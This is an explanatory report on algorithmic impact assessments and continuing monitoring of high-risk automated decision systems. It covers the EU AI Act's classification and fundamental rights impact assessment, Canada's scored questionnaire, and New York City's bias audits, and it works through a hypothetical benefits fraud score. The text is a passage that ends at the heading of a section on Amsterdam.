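# Algorithmic impact assessment and continuing monitoring of high-risk AI systems

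## What is an algorithmic impact assessment, and which systems need one?

An algorithmic impact assessment is a documented study of whom an automated system may affect, how badly, and what the organisation using it will do about the harm. Employers use automated systems to filter job applications, banks to score borrowers, police forces to estimate who may reoffend, and public agencies to check benefit claims. An assessment can cover both systems that decide cases outright and systems that produce a score or recommendation for staff to act on. Assessors write it before the system goes into use and, if the assessment is a continuing one, revise it for as long as the system is used.

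*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) argues that an assessment must cover not only the software but also the training data, the history of discrimination in the field, and the people who act on the output. For a risk assessment tool in criminal justice, for example, knowing the mathematics is not enough, because judges and police officers influence what goes into the tool and interpret what comes out. The paper also warns against defining systems so broadly that an agency would have to assess the spell-checker a public servant runs on her meeting notes.

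Four parties have a stake in the assessment. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer, such as an employer, bank or public agency, uses the system in its own work. The regulator enforces any legal duties those two have. Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, the regulator is a national market surveillance authority. The fourth party is the people whose job applications, loans or benefits the system processes, and who had no say in choosing it.

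The 2018 proposal covers only public agencies, and the agency deploying the system writes the assessment. Reisman and colleagues want agencies to be experts on their own systems and expect the assessment work to build that expertise. The first readers are the officials and elected representatives who can still stop the purchase. They also ask for enough technical detail for outside researchers to test the agency's reasoning, and a plain summary for the general public. If somebody challenges the agency, an oversight body or a court may also read the assessment.

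The assessment should inform whether an agency uses the system at all, and on what terms, so it should be done before the contract is signed. At that point the agency can still negotiate or walk away. It can, for instance, require the vendor to waive trade secrecy over test results, and if a vendor refuses any outside review, that is useful information. Once the agency has paid for the system and trained its staff, it has much less leverage.

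Agencies do not always buy the systems they use, however. The data analysis company Palantir gave its platform to the New Orleans police for free, which made the arrangement less visible to the city council. Seattle's police acquired a surveillance drone through a federal grant. Reisman and colleagues therefore tie the duty to assess a system to its deployment, regardless of how the agency acquired it. In New Orleans, the mayor's office let the Palantir contract lapse in 2018, after journalists had exposed it. An assessment would have started the argument over the platform earlier, when the city could have settled it in public.

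### Where the idea came from

Algorithmic impact assessments are modeled on environmental ones. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to evaluate how a proposed action would affect the "quality of the human environment" and to set out the results in an environmental impact statement. The statement helps the public and outside experts engage with questions that would otherwise be left to engineers and officials. Reisman and colleagues credit the process with making agencies more sensitive to environmental values, but acknowledge that it has by no means solved environmental degradation.

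Privacy impact assessments applied the same routine to personal information. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation then required data protection impact assessments from companies as well as public bodies. An organisation that finds a high risk in its processing of personal data must consult the data protection authority. These assessments already cover automated systems that use personal data to evaluate people. The 2018 proposal argues that a further kind of assessment is needed because organisations do not have to share a data protection assessment with the public, outside researchers have no built-in right to review the system, and individuals cannot challenge the result through the process. A system can also do harm without profiling anyone. For example, some predictive policing tools forecast crime by place, and the people who live there bear the consequences.

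In 2017, the legal scholar Andrew Selbst proposed "algorithmic impact statements" for predictive policing. The AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York, extended the idea to public agencies in general. New York City was about to appoint the country's first task force on automated decision-making by public agencies, and the institute's short post *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018) urged the task force to build its recommendations around such assessments. The full report by Reisman and colleagues followed in April 2018.

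Under that proposal, an agency first publishes its definition of an "automated decision system", so that the public can object if the definition leaves out something important. It then discloses each system it has or plans to acquire, including the system's purpose, reach and timetable for introduction. Next, the agency itself assesses the systems for inaccuracy, bias and harm to particular communities, and sets out how it plans to address these problems. Finally, it proposes how outside researchers will get access once a system is running. The public comments on all of this. Anyone who thinks the agency hid a system or assessed it badly can complain to an oversight body and, if that fails, go to court.

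Reisman and colleagues included that right of challenge because, they warned, an assessment without oversight could become "a checkbox that agencies mark off and forget". They also wanted agencies to renew each assessment on a schedule, for example every two years, with a new round of comments and challenges. An agency whose system and circumstances had not changed significantly could submit a minimal update. However, the agency itself judges whether anything has changed, at least until somebody disputes it, and an agency that has stopped monitoring its system will tend to miss changes.

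Variants appeared within about a year, and most of them reduced the public's role. According to *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, Canada's government began to require a checklist-style assessment from agencies that use algorithms, and companies such as Facebook and Google commissioned human rights assessments of their own products. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 bill in the US Congress, would have required companies with many users to carry out impact assessments.

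The European version is the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which Article 27 of the AI Act requires of certain deployers. They must complete it before using the system and update it if relevant elements change. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a draft template that the European Commission opened for comment in November 2026. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and report the results to the market surveillance authority. European legislators thus intended the assessment mainly for a regulator, whereas the AI Now Institute had wanted a public hearing.

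### How laws pick out high-risk systems

Nobody proposes a full assessment for every piece of software, so someone has to decide which systems need one. The AI Now Institute left that decision to each agency, while European legislators made it themselves by listing uses. A high-risk system, in this sense, is one that a law subjects to stricter duties because its use can seriously affect safety, rights or access to essentials. Laws on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI, instead apply according to the model's capability or the developer's size.

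The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can be classified as high-risk. The first applies under product safety law, when the system is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must check the product before sale. AI in robot-assisted surgery is an example. The second applies when the system's use is listed in the European Union's *Annex III*, which covers eight areas and includes uses in hiring, credit, welfare and policing.

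| Area in Annex III | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance; inferring sensitive attributes; recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic, water, gas, heating, electricity and digital networks |
| Education | Deciding admissions; marking; detecting cheating in tests |
| Employment | Targeting job advertisements; filtering applications; promotion and dismissal; monitoring workers |
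| Essential services | Eligibility for public benefits; credit scoring; pricing life and health insurance; ranking emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Assessing the reliability of evidence; estimating the risk of reoffending |
| Migration and borders | Assessing the risk a traveller poses; examining asylum and visa applications |
| Justice and democracy | Helping judges to apply the law; influencing how people vote |

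Above this category sits a short list of banned practices, such as social scoring. Below it, most AI systems carry light duties or none.

The argument for selecting systems by use is that the same technique can affect decisions much more in one office than in another. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, includes two in which a caseworker who decides on healthcare or care benefits puts questions to a chatbot. If the chatbot only supplies facts from the file, such as the applicant's age, and the caseworker checks them, the system is exempt from the high-risk duties as a narrow procedural aid. If it answers legal questions about that applicant's eligibility, it is high-risk because the answers materially influence the decision, even though the caseworker remains responsible for it.

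Whether a system is exempt can depend on how people use it once it is running. A tool that summarises medical reports for a caseworker is exempt because the caseworker is expected to review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. In an office with a backlog, staff may come to rely on the summary alone. The reason for the exemption would then no longer hold, but the software would be unchanged and nobody outside the office would know.

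The list of high-risk uses also separates some that look similar to the person affected. It includes assessing risk and setting prices for health insurance, but the European Commission reads it as excluding the handling of claims under the same policy, while accepting that the outcome might affect how far people can benefit from their insurance. Credit scoring is on the list, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. A list of uses gives organisations more certainty than a general test of harm would, but it leaves gaps like these.

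None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since July, postponed them, largely because the technical standards and national authorities they rely on were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

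### A benefits agency buys a fraud score

The running example in this report is a hypothetical public agency that pays unemployment and housing benefits. The agency buys a system from a software company, and the system scores every claim for fraud risk. A score above a set threshold triggers an investigation, in which a human decides whether the claim is honest. The company is the provider, the agency is the deployer, and the claimants are the people affected.

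The European Commission treats a system almost identical to the agency's as high-risk under the entry on public benefits, because a flag determines which applications face further scrutiny, delay, suspension or possible refusal. This holds even if the system only selects cases for investigators and never judges eligibility, since the claimant has already been singled out by the time a human investigator reviews the case. The agency can't rely on the exception for financial fraud either, because that exception belongs to the entry on credit scoring.

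Once an honest claimant is flagged, the agency may hold back her payments while it investigates, even though her rent still falls due. She has to find payslips and bank statements from months ago. An investigator who has seen a high score may read ordinary confusion in her paperwork as a sign of deceit, and the agency may then refuse her claim or demand repayment. She may never learn that a score existed. Even if she does, unfair treatment is hard to establish. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the public, says it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular prediction, and gives applications for public benefits as an example of where this makes unfairness hard to assess. EU legislators had people like her in mind when they put benefits on the list. The European Union's *Recital 58*, part of the AI Act's preamble, describes claimants as typically dependent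 on their benefits and in a vulnerable position towards the authorities that pay them.

An invented example shows how a good average can hide this kind of harm. Suppose the agency receives 100,000 claims a year, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and the system flags 2,000 claims, of which 500 are fraudulent. One in four flagged claims is then fraudulent, compared with one in a hundred of all claims. The provider could fairly advertise the score as 25 times better than picking claims at random, even though the other 1,500 flagged claims come from honest people.

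Now suppose that a fifth of claimants have irregular earnings, that fraud is no more common among them than among the rest, and that they receive 900 of the 1,500 mistaken flags. An honest claimant with irregular earnings then has about a 4.5 per cent chance of being investigated needlessly, compared with about 0.8 per cent for other honest claimants. The overall figures would not show this difference. To find it, someone at the agency has to think of irregular earnings as a possible problem, obtain the data and calculate the rate for each group. An impact assessment is supposed to make sure this happens.

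A regulator usually learns about an agency through documents the agency has written, and needs to know three things about the assessment.

An agency may have a file titled "algorithmic impact assessment" that it wrote only after the first complaints came in, long after it signed the contract. The file alone therefore doesn't prove that the agency did the assessment when it should have.

An assessment can contain false statements, even ones its author believed. For example, it may state that a flag never delays a payment when the payment software holds every flagged claim for six weeks.

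An assessment does not guarantee that anything will change. An agency can discover the sixfold gap, record it accurately, and send the record to the regulator on time without changing the threshold.

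## What does an assessment contain, and how is a system scored?

An assessor describes the system and the decision it feeds into, identifies the people affected, lists the possible harms, rates how severe and how likely each one is, chooses safeguards, decides whether to go ahead, and plans the next review. Canada's federal government has turned most of this into a questionnaire that produces a score. The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) covers much of the same content in written descriptions, and Article 27 does not require a score.

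### The steps in order

The benefits agency that is about to buy a fraud score has to describe what staff do with the score as well as what the software calculates. "The system rates claims for fraud risk" leaves out that a flag starts an investigation and may stop a payment. Under the Canadian questions, as worded in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), departments must state whether the system does something that no human does at present, whether they considered a process without automation, and what would happen if they never deployed the system. The last answer matters because, if the agency's caseworkers already find nearly as much fraud by hand, the score offers little benefit to weigh against its harm.

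The assessor next identifies the people affected. The system scores every claim, so they include claimants it never flags, as well as the partners and children who live on the same payment. The assessor then looks for groups who may fare worse than others, such as claimants with irregular earnings. Canadian departments must say which clients will suffer the most significant negative impacts and whether there are groups the system should not apply to. They must also say whether they have checked for proxies, which are variables that stand in for a protected characteristic. In the agency's data, the number of employers a claimant had last year might be a proxy for age.

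Canada's questionnaire groups harms under five headings: rights and freedoms; equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy; health and well-being; economic interests; and the sustainability of an ecosystem. A late rent payment belongs under economic interests, while an investigator's search of bank statements belongs under privacy. Departments also rate the impact on people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks. An agency loses money when its fraud system overlooks someone, whereas a person overlooked by a system that selects people for extra help goes without that help.

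Severity depends on how large the harm is, how long it lasts and whether anyone can undo it. Assessors need a separate estimate of likelihood for each group. In the earlier invented example, about 1.5 per cent of all honest claimants face a needless investigation, but 4.5 per cent of those with irregular earnings do. An assessor who used the average would understate the risk to that group by a factor of three.

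Canada's questionnaire has no separate rating for likelihood. In an older version, staff rated what the impacts on people's rights "will likely be". Under the 2025 wording, they rate the impacts a decision "could have", so a department should give a grave harm a high rating even if it expects the harm to be rare.

A safeguard is useful only if it addresses a particular harm. Human review of every flagged claim doesn't help a claimant whose payments stopped before the reviewer opened the file. Continuing payments during investigations would remove most of the economic harm. Hiding the score from investigators would make them less likely to mistake confusion for deceit. Raising the threshold for flagging claims would spare some honest claimants but let more fraud through, and the assessment should quantify both effects.

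Neither the Canadian scheme nor Article 27 sets a level of harm at which an organisation must abandon the system, so somebody has to decide whether to proceed. Even a Canadian system with the worst possible score can go ahead with approval from the top of government. It therefore helps if the agency writes down beforehand what finding would make it abandon the system, because almost any finding can look manageable once the agency has a preferred supplier and a launch date.

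Finally, the agency sets a date for the next review and lists the events that would bring it forward, such as a new version of the model or a change in the benefit rules.

### How Canada turns answers into a level

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in April 2019, and departments have had to comply since April 2020. It applies to federal systems that make an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client. An administrative decision is one that affects somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. The directive also covers systems that only support an officer's decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

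The current questionnaire in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The answers to the risk questions add up to a raw impact score of at most 169. Questions about data can contribute up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for questions about the impact on people. The rest come from questions about the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8).

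The mitigation questions add up to at most 77 points, for things like audit trails, bias tests, appeals and consultation. They affect the result in one way only:

- If the mitigation score is below 80 per cent of the maximum, the current score equals the raw impact score.
- If it is 80 per cent or more, the current score is the raw impact score minus 15 per cent.

The current score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level. Level I (little to no impact) runs from 0 to 25 per cent, Level II (moderate) from 26 to 50, Level III (high) from 51 to 75, and Level IV (very high) from 76 to 100. In one published assessment, the Government of Canada gave a system a raw score of 54 and a mitigation score of 38. A deduction for mitigation produced a current score of 46, which placed the system at Level II.

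A department needs 62 points to earn the deduction, because 80 per cent of 77 is 61.6. Points above 62 make no further difference. The deduction can lower a system by one level at most. For example, a raw score of 55 per cent becomes about 47 per cent, which moves the system from Level III to Level II, but a raw score of 65 per cent becomes about 55 per cent, which leaves it at Level III.

The table lists the main duties for each level as they stood in the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

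| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus a published account of how the system works and what data trained it | As Level III |
| Human role | None required | None required | A human makes the final decision | As Level III |
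| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head, the department's most senior official | Treasury Board |

At Level I, the department publishes a general explanation of how it makes common decisions, while at higher levels anyone who loses a benefit receives an explanation of their own case. Whatever the level, the department must test for bias before launch, monitor outcomes and tell people how they can challenge a decision.

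The government amended the directive in June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the changes made senior officials more accountable and strengthened the rules on testing and monitoring, and the questionnaire gained more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts.

Departments complete the questionnaire twice. The first time is at the start of the design phase, when the level determines which safeguards they build. The second is shortly before launch, to check that the answers fit the finished system. They publish the second version in English and French on the government's open data portal. After that they must review, approve and update it on a schedule, and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Secretariat sets no fixed interval but suggests more frequent reviews for systems that are at Level III or IV, affect many people,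 or operate in surroundings that change quickly.

A department that adds safeguards after launch does not automatically move to a lower level. It has to complete a new assessment first.

### Scoring the fraud system

Suppose the benefits agency is a Canadian federal department. The answers below are to real questions in their 2025 wording, but the points are invented. The total for each area stays within its official maximum.

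| Area | Some of the agency's answers | Assumed points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | The programme serves disadvantaged groups; it draws public scrutiny | 12 | 22 |
| System | A private company developed and configured it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | It is a trade secret and hard to explain | 8 | 15 |
| Decision | It concerns social assistance | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | It applies to all claimants; effects can last for months; the economic impact is high | 33 | 52 |
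| Data | It uses personal information from several sources and connects to other IT systems | 32 | 55 |
| Total | | 95 | 169 |

A raw score of 95 is 56 per cent of the maximum, which puts the system at Level III.

Now suppose the agency's mitigation score is 61, one point short of the deduction. The agency then changes its answer from "no" to "yes" on a mitigation question about training staff on automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily. If that answer is worth one point, the mitigation score rises to 62 and the deduction lowers the current score from 95 to 80.75. That is 48 per cent of the maximum, so the system is now at Level II.

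At the lower level, the agency no longer needs the deputy head's approval or a published description of the training data, and the directive no longer requires a human to make the final decision. Staff do not have to complete training courses either, even though a promise of staff training lowered the level. At the design stage, the agency only has to say that it will undertake this training. If the training never took place, the agency can correct its answer in the second questionnaire, before launch.

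Any scheme with thresholds will have cases close to the line, but most thresholds separate systems that differ slightly in risk. Here, the risk to claimants hardly changed. A deduction that grew gradually with the mitigation score would reduce the effect of a single answer.

### What the European assessment contains

The EU does not use levels, and every deployer covered by Article 27 must produce the same six elements. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (Scott, 2025) explains that the duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life or health insurance. Systems in critical infrastructure are exempt.

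This leaves out many deployers of high-risk systems. A private company that uses a high-risk system to filter job applications doesn't have to do a FRIA unless it provides a public service. The benefits agency must do one because it is a public body. Its answers to the six elements of Article 27(1) might look like this.

| What Article 27(1) requires | What the benefits agency might write |
|---|---|
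| The deployer's processes in which it will use the system, in line with the system's intended purpose | The score selects claims for investigation before the first payment |
| How long and how often it will use the system | On every new claim, for the three years of the contract |
| The categories of people and groups likely to be affected in this context | All claimants and their households; separately, claimants with irregular earnings |
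| The specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account the provider's information | Needless investigations and late payments, with error rates for each group |
| How it will carry out human oversight, following the instructions for use | Who investigates a flag, how long they have, and whether they can overrule it |
| What it will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints | Who can suspend the system, how a claimant complains, and how fast held payments go out |

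The fourth element is the hardest for the agency to complete alone. The provider must supply information about the system's performance, but may never have tested the score on people with irregular earnings. If so, the agency has to find out for itself or write something vague. Article 27(1) also does not explicitly include two of the seven steps, rating severity and deciding whether to proceed. A deployer could therefore describe a serious risk and a complaints procedure without doing either.

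The assessment covers the first use of a system. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on the provider's existing assessment. A small town therefore need not start afresh when a neighbouring town uses the same software in the same way, but it can also easily copy text that describes the other town's claimants instead of its own. Article 27 requires an update only when the deployer itself considers that one of the six elements has changed or is out of date, whereas Canada's directive requires scheduled reviews.

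The deployer must send the completed template to the market surveillance authority but does not need the authority's approval before using the system. Article 27 also does not require the deployer to publish the full assessment, which a Canadian department would have to do.

Most deployers will also have to complete a data protection impact assessment under the General Data Protection Regulation. The FRIA complements it, so the agency need not repeat what that assessment already covers. The data protection assessment may well cover why the agency needs bank records and who can see them, but it is less likely to cover what happens to a tenant whose housing benefit arrives six weeks late, which the FRIA would have to add.

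The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* (16 November 2026) describes the draft as a questionnaire that follows the structure of Article 27(1) of the AI Act. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act, wrote the template with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. An accompanying draft explanatory notice covers which deployers must do an assessment and when, and how their duty relates to the provider's obligations. Comments are open until 15 January 2027.

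The European Commission also asked deployers to volunteer to try the template on one of their own systems, and said it might select among them to balance uses, sizes and countries. This trial could be more informative than the written comments because it can show whether a small public body is able to answer the questions with the information its provider gives it. The Commission plans to turn the final template into an online tool.

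To rate the risks rather than only describe them, a deployer needs a method from elsewhere. The Catalan Data Protection Authority published one in January 2025. For each right, the assessor rates how probable the harm is, how many people are exposed to it, how serious it is, and how much effort it would take to overcome. The first two ratings are combined into a likelihood and the last two into a severity, and a table converts the likelihood and severity into a risk level for that right. The assessor repeats the rating after choosing safeguards.

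The main difference from the Canadian method is that the Catalan one produces no overall score. In Canada, the agency's good answers about data security can offset a bad one about claimants' income, because all the points go into the same sum. Under the Catalan method, a high risk of discrimination stays high however well the agency protects privacy. But it is harder to attach duties to several separate ratings. With a single level, a department can see at once whether it needs an outside expert.

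### The organisation chooses its own answers

Both designs depend on the honesty and curiosity of the organisation being assessed. A published Canadian case involving unemployment benefits shows how much discretion this gives the organisation.

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* concerns a machine learning model for Employment Insurance, the country's unemployment benefit. Staff recalculate the benefit when new information arrives about a claim, and about 300,000 such recalculations arise each year. For claims that have ended or gone dormant, the model predicts whether a recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit. The department can then close the cases where the model predicts no change and assign its officers to the others.

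The system received a raw score of 30 on an older version of the questionnaire, which placed it at Level I. Eighteen of the 30 points came from questions about data, such as whether the system uses personal information and connects to other IT systems. The department rated the impact on rights, on equality and privacy, on health, on economic interests and on the environment as "little to no impact", which added one point each. It also answered that its clients were not particularly vulnerable, whereas EU legislators considered people who depend on public benefits to be vulnerable.

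The department's written reasons do little to support these ratings. To explain why the effects on people's rights would be small, the department wrote that the model would reduce the backlog and ease the workload on officers. It gave the same paragraph as its reason for the rating on equality and privacy, and again for how long the effects would last. It also ticked "content generation" as the system's capability, although the model sorts claims into three categories. Some of the ratings may well be right even so. Many recalculations probably change nothing, and as safeguards, officers check a random sample of the closed cases by hand and carry out the recalculation if a client inquires.

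The answer on economic interests is more informative. The department reported that the model identifies claims with no change at a rate of 90 per cent, and said that in the worst case it would misclassify a claim that was due a higher benefit. That claimant would not receive the money she was owed unless a spot check or her own inquiry reopened the file. The department disclosed this and still chose the lowest rating, which the scoring allowed because written explanations carry no points.

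The level then determines how much outside scrutiny the system gets. Level I systems get no expert review, so a department that gives its system low ratings also avoids the reviewer who might have questioned them. When a review is required, the department picks the expert, who may work for another public body or for a contractor the department pays.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells staff to select the option with the lowest score if they do not know the answer to a question. This is prudent for mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for risk questions it favors agencies that have not investigated. An agency that has never compared error rates between groups does not know that claimants with irregular earnings are worse off, and it can choose a low rating in good faith. If it had run the comparison, it would have to choose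 a higher one. Giving unknown risks the highest score would encourage agencies to investigate, but it would also impose duties on cautious early projects that may not need them.

There is still a reasonable case for self-assessment. The agency knows its own procedures better than an outsider, and staff who have to work through 65 questions may discover problems they would have overlooked in a consultant's report. Publishing the answers, rather than sending them only to a regulator, also helps because anyone can read the Employment Insurance answers and disagree with them.

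Canada has also tried to require more detailed answers. Under the 2025 wording, a department that rates the effect on rights must name the human rights frameworks it considered and the risks it found. If it has not tested how the system performs for different groups, it must say why. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that expert reviewers examine the assessment as well as the system, and that a senior official approve a summary of how the system meets the directive and send it to the Secretariat before launch. These changes make a careless answer easier to spot and attach a person's name to it, but they do not bring in a second person to choose the ratings.

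### Participation by affected people

Claimants could fill some of the gaps. Someone who drives a taxi and cleans offices would probably tell the agency early on that her payslips never match her bank statements, a problem that an official with a monthly salary might not think of.

Current rules give affected people much less of a say than the 2018 proposal did. Article 27 of the AI Act does not require deployers to consult anyone, though the Act's preamble suggests that they could involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate. The General Data Protection Regulation goes slightly further for data protection assessments, requiring organisations to seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives, but only "where appropriate".

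Canada's questionnaire has four scored questions on consultation. Departments state whether they consulted the clients who will be most affected and those the system will harm, and they must give a reason if they did not. They also list the concerns raised and explain how they dealt with them. A department can truthfully record that it consulted even if it heard strong objections and went ahead anyway.

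The scoring gives departments very little incentive to consult. Consultation accounts for at most 10 of the 77 mitigation points. The deduction requires only 62, so a department can consult nobody, inside or outside government, and still earn it in full from the other 67. For Employment Insurance, the department consulted its own legal, privacy, policy, data and communications staff, but nobody outside the federal government. The internal consultation earned one point, and leaving out claimants had no effect on the system's level.

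The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends including affected people in consultations on the expert review at Levels II to IV "where possible". The experts must hold a suitable security clearance or be able to obtain one, which may be sensible for a border system but would keep most claimants from serving as reviewers.

When the agency consults claimants matters at least as much as whether it consults them. Before it signs the contract, claimants can still argue for a different threshold, for continued payments during investigations, or for no fraud score at all. If it waits until the second questionnaire, shortly before launch, they can do little more than comment on the wording of the letters. Canada's form requires departments to record the stage at which each consultation took place, so readers of the published assessment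 can at least tell whether it came early or late.

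## How does continuing assessment differ from a one-off audit?

In its pre-launch assessment, the benefits agency predicts how the fraud score will affect claimants. Once the system is running, the agency can check that prediction. It can hire an auditor to examine the system against stated criteria for a fixed date or period. It can also keep collecting evidence and updating its own assessment.

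| | One-off audit | Continuing assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question to answer | Did the system meet these criteria in this period? | Whom does the system harm now, and do the safeguards still work? |
| Timing | A set date, sometimes repeated every year | From before the purchase until the agency retires the system |
| Who does the work | Usually an outsider | The organisation using the system, with information from the provider |
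| Evidence | Records from the period, or test data | Outcomes, complaints, staff decisions, changes to the software and its surroundings |
| What a bad result triggers | A finding in a report; the law or the contract determines the rest | A new threshold, another safeguard or withdrawal, if the organisation acts on what it finds |

An auditor has no stake in launching the system on time, and fixed criteria make results comparable across organisations. But an auditor who works only to the criteria will miss any harm the criteria leave out. Audit researchers regard the discovery of new harms as underserved, according to *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026). The agency's own staff are better placed to notice that held payments are causing evictions, but they also have more reason to downplay the problem.

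Continuing assessment and one-off audits work best together, because an auditor can test the continuing assessment itself. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes audit criteria for hiring tools that cover the organisation's governance and risk assessment as well as a bias calculation. The audited organisation analyses its tool for bias, and the auditor judges whether it did so in good faith. At the benefits agency, an auditor could trace 50 claims flagged in March through the payment software to check the assessment's statement that a flag never delays a payment.

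### New York's yearly bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 relies on periodic audits. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer may use an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Auditors do not count as independent if they helped build, distribute or use the tool, work for the employer or vendor, or have a financial interest in either.

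The compulsory part of the audit is arithmetic. The auditor divides the number of people the tool selected from a group by the number who applied, which gives the group's selection rate, and then calculates:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

In the department's worked example, the tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7 per cent) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6 per cent). The impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 ÷ 51.7, or 0.84. The auditor also calculates impact ratios for each sex and for each combination of sex with race or ethnicity, because a tool could have acceptable ratios for women and for Black applicants but a poor one for Black women.

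Some of these combined groups are tiny. In the example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, a selection rate 0.79 times that of white men. One more selection would have raised this ratio to 0.90. The rule allows the auditor to omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, if the summary explains why and still reports the group's selection rate. The auditor could therefore leave out the only ratio in the example that falls below 0.8.

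That figure matters because of the federal four-fifths rule, under which US agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. New York sets no pass mark, and the federal one is losing official support. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines containing it rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had scheduled for November 2026 a final rule rescinding parts of the guidelines, according to the National Law Review. Paretti, Gokturk and Goldstein (2026) report in *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* that the EEOC also proposed in July to abolish the form from which New York takes its list of groups. The city can still require the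 calculation, but it may have to write its own list.

Local Law 144 "does not require any specific actions" after an audit, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, although laws against discrimination still apply. In one example from the city's rule, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. Under Local Law 144, an employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool.

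The city chose a ratio that can be calculated without knowing who would have done the job well, which makes it practical for a tool already in use. But *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) warns that the ratio alone is a misleading test of fairness. A tool that selected men and women at the same rate, but picked the best men and random women, would have a perfect ratio. A tool that rejected every applicant over 50 might have one too, because the audit compares applicants only by sex, race and ethnicity.

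For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023), a paper on the city's metrics, argues that this can underestimate bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group score above the median of 50. The men in the top half all score over 80, and the women in the top half all score under 60. The impact ratio is 1.00, but if the employer interviews the top 20 applicants, all 20 will be men.

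People who don't state their sex or race are also left out of the calculation, because the city forbids auditors to infer it. The summary must include their number. In the worked example there are 250, about 9 per cent of everyone the tool assessed. If 50 of them were Black women whom the tool had rejected, the ratio for Black women would fall from 0.88 to 0.67. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) proposes nine disclosures to help readers avoid misreading published rates, after finding cases where a figure the auditor had calculated but omitted supported the opposite conclusion. New York's rules leave much of this to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the auditor decides how to gain access to the tool, what further evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

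### How a tool can pass in January and fail in June

An audit result can go out of date even if nobody changes the software. Suppose a hiring tool selects 60 per cent of applicants with an unbroken work history and 30 per cent of those with a gap. In January, 500 men and 500 women apply. In spring, the employer starts advertising through a programme for parents returning to work, so many more of the women who apply have gaps. The men's applications stay the same.

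| Applicants | Unbroken history | Gap | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, January and June | 400 | 100 | 270 | 54% |
| Women, January | 350 | 150 | 255 | 51% |
| Women, June | 150 | 350 | 195 | 39% |

The impact ratio for women falls from 51 ÷ 54 = 0.94 in January to 39 ÷ 54 = 0.72 in June, so the tool no longer meets the four-fifths rule. The employer can still rely on the January audit until the following January.

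Even the next audit may miss the problem. If the auditor pools one month like January with one like June, the tool has selected 450 of 1,000 women and 540 of 1,000 men. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.83, which passes. The city also lets auditors combine data from several employers, which could dilute the June figures further.

The drop in the ratio does not prove that the tool is unfair. The tool treats a man and a woman with the same history identically, and a gap in that history might be relevant to readiness for a particular job. But in January the penalty for gaps made little difference to women as a group, so the employer had little reason to ask whether it was justified. By June the penalty does make a difference, and an employer that checks its figures every month can ask whether it is justified while the applicants are still waiting for an answer.

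### Amsterdam's Smart Check

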